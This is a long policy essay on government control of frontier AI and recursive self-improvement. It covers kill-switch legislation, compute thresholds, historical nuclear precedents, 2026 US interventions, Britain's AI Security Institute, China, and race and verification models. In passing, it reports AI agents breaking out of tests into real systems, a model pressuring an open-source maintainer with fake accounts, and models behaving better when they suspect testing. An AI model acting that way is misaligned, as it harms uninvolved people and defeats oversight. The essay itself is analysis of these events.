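Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order a company to take any of these steps.

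The bill favours speed over appeals. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to preserve the model's weights, which would let it restart the model if the order was a mistake.

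The government might still learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred. A model hiding its abilities from a monitor would count as an incident even if it did no damage, while other kinds of incident require at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic losses. Very fast self-improvement would not count if the models appeared to behave.

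The definition also leaves out incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking structured tests when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the bill did not cover the incident that made the bill seem urgent. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. Congress could settle this by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

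Another gap in the bill is that it applies only to companies that offer a qualifying system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A laboratory that used its models only internally would be exempt, however capable they were. Even for a company the bill covers, lawyers could dispute whether an order could apply to its unreleased models.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Based on third-quarter figures, that is about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue. A company that expected a decisive lead might choose to pay it. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene. But neither a fine nor a court order would stop copies of an AI that had already escaped from the company's computers.

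### How a fixed threshold loses its grip

Many rules apply to a model based on its compute, because companies can count operations before they know what the model can do. Better algorithms weaken such rules by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, after *t* years a developer can reach the same capability with 1/*g*ᵗ of the original compute.

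Suppose it takes 10²⁵ operations today to train a model that can do month-long research projects by itself, and a law covers every model trained with at least that many. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then two years from now a developer can train an equally capable model with a ninth as much, and the law will not cover it. The current rate appears to be faster. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, or increases about 6.3-fold a year.

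| Years after the law takes effect | Operations needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Operations needed if it halves every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, the limit is off by a factor of 40 after two years. If automated research doubled the pace of these improvements, the limit would be off by that much after one year.

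Officials could lower the limit every year, as the Sanders and Casar bill would allow, but it would cover more and more harmless projects. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10²³ operations, so by the third year a limit that kept up with the faster rate could cover specialized scientific models of about that size. A fixed limit would still cover the newest frontier models, because developers use more compute for each generation, but it would miss models trained with less compute that had abilities considered dangerous when the law passed.

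The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A dollar threshold would weaken even faster than one set in operations, because the same sum buys more operations each year while a given ability requires fewer. The bill would have the secretary update the definitions annually to help offset this.

A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research would be more reliable. It would cover many small experiments as well as large training runs, and a company that found a better algorithm would not fall below it unless the company also cut its budget. The threshold would miss a small group that had stolen a frontier model or found a much cheaper method, so a government would still need a way to test what a model can do.

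## How governments have performed so far

Most proposals for controlling recursive self-improvement rely on powers that governments do not yet have. But the United States once took complete control of a dangerous technology, and in 2026 American, British and Chinese officials had some influence over frontier AI. These cases give some idea of how governments would use greater powers.

### The Manhattan Project

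In September 1942 the US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of building an atomic bomb, and his organization exploded the first one in July 1945. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Nobody knew which method of making bomb fuel would work, so Groves paid for several at once and started building factories before scientists had finished the research. In the summer of 1944, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory realized that their design for a plutonium bomb would fail. Within weeks the director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized the laboratory around a different design.

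This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a single authority can change course quickly. It also weakens Hayek's argument a little, because Groves funded a variety of approaches that would otherwise have had to come from competition. But he had only one product to make, and a test could show beyond doubt whether it worked, while no such test exists for whether an AI system is aligned.

The Manhattan Project was worse at keeping secrets, even with isolated sites, armed guards and wartime censorship. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a near copy in 1949. Aschenbrenner's first reason for wanting government command was to prevent theft, but the Fuchs case shows that government command does not guarantee this.

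The Manhattan Project also outlasted its original purpose, which was to build a bomb before Germany did. By the end of 1944, American investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project carried on. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany was no longer a competitor. A government that set up an AI project to beat China might find it just as hard to slow down if China fell behind.

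### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and laboratories. The law gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb. Companies ran many of the factories under contract, but they could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. The country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power plant opened only at the end of 1957.

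Some opponents of nationalizing AI cite this history. OODA Loop summarizes an opinion piece that blames the Commission for putting weapons ahead of electricity and claims that nuclear power could otherwise have become almost free. The Commission did put weapons first, but the claim about prices is hard to believe. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plants, and private owners have not built them cheaply either.

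Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, and critics doubted that it would enforce strict rules against an industry it was trying to create. Congress gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This episode is the best historical evidence for keeping the developer of a technology separate from the body that judges its safety.

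### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In 1942 no company knew how to build an atomic bomb. The US government recruited the physicists, mostly from universities, paid for the plants and was the only customer. In 2026 a few companies hold most of the knowledge needed to train a frontier model, they or their cloud providers own the data centres, and they have customers around the world. A government that took over a frontier developer would take over a working business and the services that depend on it, whereas the Manhattan Project started with almost nothing.

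AI training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose inputs, as Anthropic admits in a passage Goldstein quotes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) adds that thousands of startups, academic laboratories and open-source groups work on AI, while nuclear technology needs expensive installations that few states have. This contrast is less true at the frontier, where only a few companies can afford the largest data centres.

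### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the first major American intervention of 2026, officials tried to remove a company's limits on how its AI could be used. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude.

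Amodei (2026) made the dispute public on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that officials had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

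On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that Anthropic would challenge the decision in court and that most of its customers were unaffected.

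Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the results conflicted. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company, because the first statute requires an adversary who engages in sabotage or subversion. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the second statute. The majority held that a developer "manipulates" a product by training in restrictions on what it will do, whatever the developer's motive. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

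The appeals court's reading could discourage safety work. A company that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests also restricts what the product will do, so it might face the same label if officials disliked the restriction. The courts also ruled at about the time the 180 days ran out, or later, which is too late to help a company if six months of AI progress matter as much as its supporters and critics believe.

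The first time officials are known to have threatened a frontier AI developer with the Defense Production Act, they wanted fewer safeguards, whereas supporters of a government-led project hope the state would use the Act to make AI development safer. An elected government might reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations to support, but a government that wants unrestricted use of a model is not well placed to judge what safeguards the model should have.

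### The June executive order

Because frontier models were getting better at hacking, the administration tried a more systematic approach. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Agencies would then design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under that framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

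The president had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access and some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order barely addresses recursive self-improvement. Its deadlines are counted back from the date when a company plans to share a model, and by then the company may have been using the model in its own research for months. A system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not be covered at all.

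The order also shifted influence from the government's main testers to its security officials. Within about a week, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after days in the job, and some officials attributed the request to the feud with Anthropic.

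### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

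The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

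Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported its account in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. One official gave Politico a different account of how the dispute had reached that stage, saying that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. Acting first might also have made sense if officials could not yet tell how serious the bypass was. But that would justify a pause of a few days better than one of 19, because government experts could have quickly run the comparison with weaker models.

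Officials made Anthropic withdraw its best models within hours, but they interrupted only its sales. The company's American employees could keep using the models for research, although losing access must have hampered their foreign colleagues.

The order also gave other companies little guidance. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that it was an unpublished letter that never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government prints its rules. The letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with officials on the release of future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Other companies could tell from the news that cooperation mattered, but not which abilities would lead to an order.

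### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get the new model at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at about 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI had shown the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve customers individually.

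OpenAI complied but objected in the same statement, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

The 12-day delay was short compared with the waiting periods Amodei has proposed, and it applied only to customers. OpenAI could meanwhile use GPT-5.6 freely inside the company. If anything, delaying a release widens the gap between what a company can do and what outsiders know it can do.

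### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and told a handful of companies at a meeting that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry worries that firms outside the meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI submitted Astra, and Altman called the review "productive".

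Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but still declined to produce the key documents. The government replied on 30 October, listing 30 records totaling 60 pages and withholding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) says they include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.

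There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and might help attackers too. A government can still publish a rule while keeping its tests secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of encryption, where export rules publicly stated the permitted key length while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. An equivalent for AI would tell developers roughly which abilities trigger a review.

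### Is it licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He explains his reasoning more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. The president's officials decide what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it. He argues that these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. After what happened to Anthropic in June, no company could treat a request from the government as optional.

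People with different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system as involuntary licensing on the day OpenAI limited its release. Just Security argued that the order alone does not give the administration legal authority to create a licensing scheme, because it cites no statute that would allow one, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

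Both arguments can be right. A court can strike down a formal permit requirement, but not a company's decision to agree to a request. Such pressure works only while the company fears something worse, and it gives the company none of the protections of a real licence, such as published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. Conner's description fits June and July well. It is harder to tell whether it fits the later reviews, because so little is known about them.

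Even if the system is considered a form of licensing, it applies only to release, so a developer can build any model without first asking permission.

The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes a more orderly division of labour. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department could restrict one only based on a written finding from CAISI. An order to suspend a public model would need evidence of broad, ongoing harm, would go to committees of Congress within 48 hours and would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The 19-day shutdown was shorter than that limit, so the requirement for a written finding would have mattered more than the expiry date. Because a finding takes time to write, officials would need a faster route for a model that was escaping or attacking something, perhaps an order lasting a few days while CAISI wrote its finding.

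The proposal depends on CAISI becoming stronger, but the Atlantic Council's analysis describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. The analysis also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to an order against them.

### Congress after the elections

In 2026 officials relied on older laws that Congress had not written for frontier AI. The midterm elections on 3 November gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice.

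The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Incoming committee leaders have promised to use these powers to examine AI companies' safety incidents, among other subjects. Congress might learn more about the secret framework this way than the courts have so far. Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto with everyone voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

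Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge. Some want a special panel on AI, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Without the panel, responsibility for recursive self-improvement could be split among committees for commerce, defence, intelligence and banking, much as it is among agencies now.

Some legislators show signs of learning faster. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes when an AI system malfunctions and tell colleagues what it finds. Representative Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by the end of November.

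### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has tried to build expertise in advanced AI before creating powers to regulate it. In 2023 the government set up an institute to test advanced AI, recruited staff from leading companies and universities, and made it a research body with no regulatory role. The institute, called the AI Security Institute since 2025, gets access to models through agreements with developers. It was one of the outside groups that tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

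The institute's tests of hacking ability have kept up with the models. It builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can break into them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published in December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. That network had no deliberately planted weakness, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

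These results give a government an independent measurement of a dangerous ability. They need careful reading because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The speed of the models' progress is also a warning. The institute's test went from almost out of reach to fully beaten in about eight months, so the institute now needs a harder one to measure further progress.

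The institute also had an accident in July, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and hacking safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from suspecting a test rather than from better values.

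A public body with expert staff therefore made the same kind of mistake as the companies it tests, which let their agents reach real systems in the same year. This is a serious objection to the idea that moving research into government would be enough to make it safe. However, the institute published a detailed investigation within about three months, including findings that embarrassed itself and Anthropic.

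### China

China's government has stronger formal powers over its developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government holds a veto over which AI products people in the country can use and what those products may output. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion.

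Under a technical standard from 2024, a provider must draw at least 1,000 test questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Incitement to subvert state power is near the top of the list of unacceptable content. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material.

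China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organizations that develop or use it without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could use an unreleased model to design its successor without going through the assessment the rules require. A 2024 national safety framework mentions the risk of losing control of AI, but it is nonbinding guidance. The government has also let companies publish the weights of leading models, and regulators cannot recall weights once they are published.

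Chinese officials could probably stop a company quickly. In November 2020 they suspended what would have been the world's largest share offering, by the financial technology company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Their light regulation of AI research therefore looks more like a choice than a lack of power. They want the economic and military benefits, and they have focused on what the public reads, which is the risk they care about most.

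China's strict rules on content have not prevented rapid progress either. In May, CAISI judged one leading Chinese model to be about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged another to be comparable to an American model about six months old. This is some evidence against the claim that any firm regulation will cripple an AI industry, though rules on content may hinder researchers much less than rules on research would.

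### Speed, aim, expertise and accountability

The cases differ most in what officials were trying to achieve and who could check them.

| Case | Speed | Aim | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A bomb in under three years | A single weapon, even after the German threat had faded | Leading scientists worked for the project | Very few members of Congress knew about it |
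| Atomic Energy Commission | Slow to open nuclear power to companies | Weapons first, with promotion and safety in one body | Strong, through its laboratories | Congress eventually abolished it |
| US executive in 2026 | Hours to shut down a model, 19 days to restore it | Military use and hacking, with little attention to research | Testers existed, but security officials gained influence over them | Unpublished orders, a secret framework and slow courts |
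| UK AI Security Institute | New tests beaten within months | Measuring dangerous abilities | Strong, though its own containment failed | Published its mistakes, but cannot block a model |
| China | Fast when leaders see a threat | Public content more than research | Detailed tests of content | Few independent checks on the state |

Once officials had decided to act, speed was rarely the main obstacle, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an emergency brake. Knowing when to use it was harder. The body with the best public record of testing had no power to stop anything, and the officials who stopped Fable did so over abilities that older models shared.

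None of these governments was trying to slow recursive self-improvement, so their record does not show whether a determined government could. They did act on dangers that officials already understood, such as a stolen weapon, a hacked network or a subversive answer. When AI gradually takes over a laboratory's research, no such event occurs until something goes wrong, and no government has yet made a company stop because AI was taking over its research.

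## Can one state control it while others compete?

A government that stopped a company at home would still have to consider companies abroad. If the United States halted its own developers for a year and China did not, recursive self-improvement could continue in China, beyond American officials' control. Whether slowing down makes sense for a state depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and those expectations depend on what it can verify.

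### Two states, two choices

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to slow their AI development or race. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states slow down, they share the benefits at fairly low risk. If both race, each has some chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe is high. If only one races, both still face that risk, but only the one that races gains power.

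With these payoffs, A does best to slow if B slows (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0), so its choice depends on how much it trusts B to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so A should slow only if *p* is above one half.

Now suppose each state can detect the other racing four times out of five, early enough to join the race on equal terms. If B cheats, A loses less than before, because it usually ends up with 1 instead of 0. A also gets less from cheating, because B usually notices. A should now slow if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that B will slow too.

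A state that expects to win outright might value racing alone at 4. Racing then beats slowing whatever the other side does, so trust alone can't make slowing the better choice, but verification can. If the other side keeps its word and would catch cheating with probability *q*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 from both sides slowing once *q* exceeds one third. Verification can therefore change the choice even when it is far from certain to catch cheating, but it has to be quick. If AI is progressing at ten times today's pace, a state that learns of cheating three months late may have no way to catch up.

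The two governments may also disagree about what the payoffs are. A leader who thinks losing control of AI is a real danger will see little value in racing alone. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over a hoax, so he presumably thinks racing alone would be very valuable.

### How a small lead makes a race dangerous

Carl Shulman argued in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) that a very fast intelligence explosion raises the reward for arriving first, because a small lead could become decisive. But it also raises the risk of an accident that harms everyone, including the winner, which gives rivals a stronger common interest in control than they have in most arms races.

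*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the race mathematically. Each team has a certain capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins. The winner's safety level, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The teams differ in their enmity, *e*, which is how much they mind losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

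Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it a chance of success of just under *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up, where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up gambles if *s* − *Δ* is larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader cannot choose a safety level above *Δ*/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, this limits the leader to a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the limit rises to 60%.

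Extra teams can also make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut its precautions, whereas one that is unsure may keep some.

This is a weaker argument against inspections than it seems, because the teams in the model can't make a deal. The harmful knowledge is about how capable a rival is, while an inspector would check whether the rival is keeping its word. An inspection scheme should therefore verify compliance thoroughly while revealing as little as possible about each side's progress.

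### Keeping a lead

Many American officials would avoid the problem by keeping the United States far enough ahead that it could slow down for a while and still finish first. They would do this by limiting China's access to AI chips and protecting American models from theft.

Until recently the chip controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import an advanced American chip could rent time on one in another country. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Commerce Department moved to close it on 16 November 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet President Xi Jinping. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

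The rule could matter a lot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

In September Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But CAISI's comparisons from May and July put it at six to eight months. Those comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real lead may be longer.

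The lag of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is much the same question, because the best of them are Chinese. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on a widely used index in early December, a month after its weights became public. The American companies' lead, whatever its size, is therefore a lead over everyone with enough chips to run such a model, not only over the Chinese government.

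Better software steadily reduces an advantage in chips. At the present rate, the compute needed for a given model falls tenfold in about 15 months. A country with a tenth of the chips would therefore be about 15 months behind if it got the same software improvements as everyone else. If automated research doubled the pace of those improvements, the delay would shrink to seven or eight months. Chip controls delay rivals longer when the leader also keeps its methods secret, but a successful theft could eliminate most of that delay in a day.

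The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best that Chinese companies may buy under licence, but they have ordered few. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China building its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls will work through the period in which the outcome of an intelligence explosion is likely to be decided, but they would be a poor basis for restraining China over several decades. They may not last that long, since Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

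A more basic objection is that a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader uses some of it to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the leader understands the danger, so in its model the leader always slows down. If the American lead is six months, two 90-day waits of the kind Amodei proposes could use all of it. Trump has said he wants to keep the whole lead, and his reason for controlling chips is to win. Someone who supports the controls to gain time for safety is therefore relying on Trump to change his mind or on a later president to use the lead that way.

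If American developers, who are in the lead, slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American publications and can train their models on the outputs of American ones. They would probably not stop, and nobody knows how much they would slow down.

A lead can also frighten the country that is behind. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresaw this might take or threaten preemptive action.

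### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think this fear could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that any great power that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project, because it would expect to be either dominated by the rival or harmed by a system the rival could not control. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the strategic situation of the leading powers.

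The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with spying on the rival project. A state might then secretly corrupt a training run, perhaps with help from an insider, and later launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centres far from cities and to make these steps clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. A state that expected sabotage to defeat its bid for dominance would not make one, even without a treaty.

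For deterrence to work, a state must be able to detect when its rival crosses the line. Cold War deterrence depended on events that were hard to miss, such as a missile launch. Strong recursion would begin inside a company, on computers that were already running. METR, which had access to Anthropic, reported a change of pace there about 13 months late, and a foreign intelligence service would have to be much quicker. If a state attacked too early, it would start a conflict over ordinary software research, and if it waited for proof, the intelligence explosion might be over.

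States could draw a line that is easier to see, for example by treating any data centre above a certain size as a threat if its owner refused to admit inspectors. But the rival would first have to agree to inspections, which is most of what an arms-control agreement involves.

The threat must also be believable, but sabotage may not do lasting damage. The Stuxnet virus, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran's uranium enrichment recovered. Training programs save their progress, a model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and a company that loses one data centre can move to another. Quietly corrupting a developer's work might be more effective than destroying it. A developer that suspected this would have to recheck months of results, and repeated attacks might slow a project for years.

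Bombing would be harder to recover from, but the data centres that matter most belong to two countries with nuclear weapons. China might bomb a data centre in Texas to stop a training run if it believed it faced permanent defeat, but the threat would deter the United States only if American leaders knew that China believed this. An American president who thinks AI is "almost completely good" could easily misjudge how frightened Beijing was.

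While the United States leads, the threat of sabotage falls mainly on American projects. The threat restrains the leader, but it does not give any government control over what the leader's companies do below the line that would provoke sabotage. It also would not help if two states stayed below that line and both lost control of their systems. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to share this worry. In an essay of 22 November, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

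Accidents make the arrangement more fragile. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the way OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was a mistake or the start of an attack.

### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement would address the racing problem directly by giving each state a reason to believe that the other had slowed. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its conditions are that well-resourced laboratories in more than one country stop under the same terms, that each can confirm the others have stopped, and that no bad actor can use the pause to get ahead in secret. It admits that a company that quietly continued could take the lead.

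Anthropic adds that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is ahead. Nearly the same is true of a single country, except that a country can also offer its own restraint in negotiations.

Verification would mostly check how chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could oversee AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips without exposing one another's secrets. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.

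In a simplified case, two states agree not to train any model with more than a set number of operations, and a monitoring device helps check that they comply. The device records what goes in and out of a group of chips and stores a digital fingerprint of it, which reveals nothing by itself but which nobody can change later. Inspectors then choose a few periods at random, and the company reruns the work from those periods in a sealed facility that both states trust. The inspectors check that the results match the fingerprints and that the work was what the company had declared, without taking the model's weights away. If the company had declared that it was answering customers' questions but was really training a new model, the results would not match.

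Independent layers help because a cheat has to evade all of them. If six layers each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of at least one catching it would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. That is far above the one third required in the example of the tempted state. But the 30% is invented, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies. They also want safeguards against abuse, since a system that can inspect every large data centre would give whoever ran it great power.

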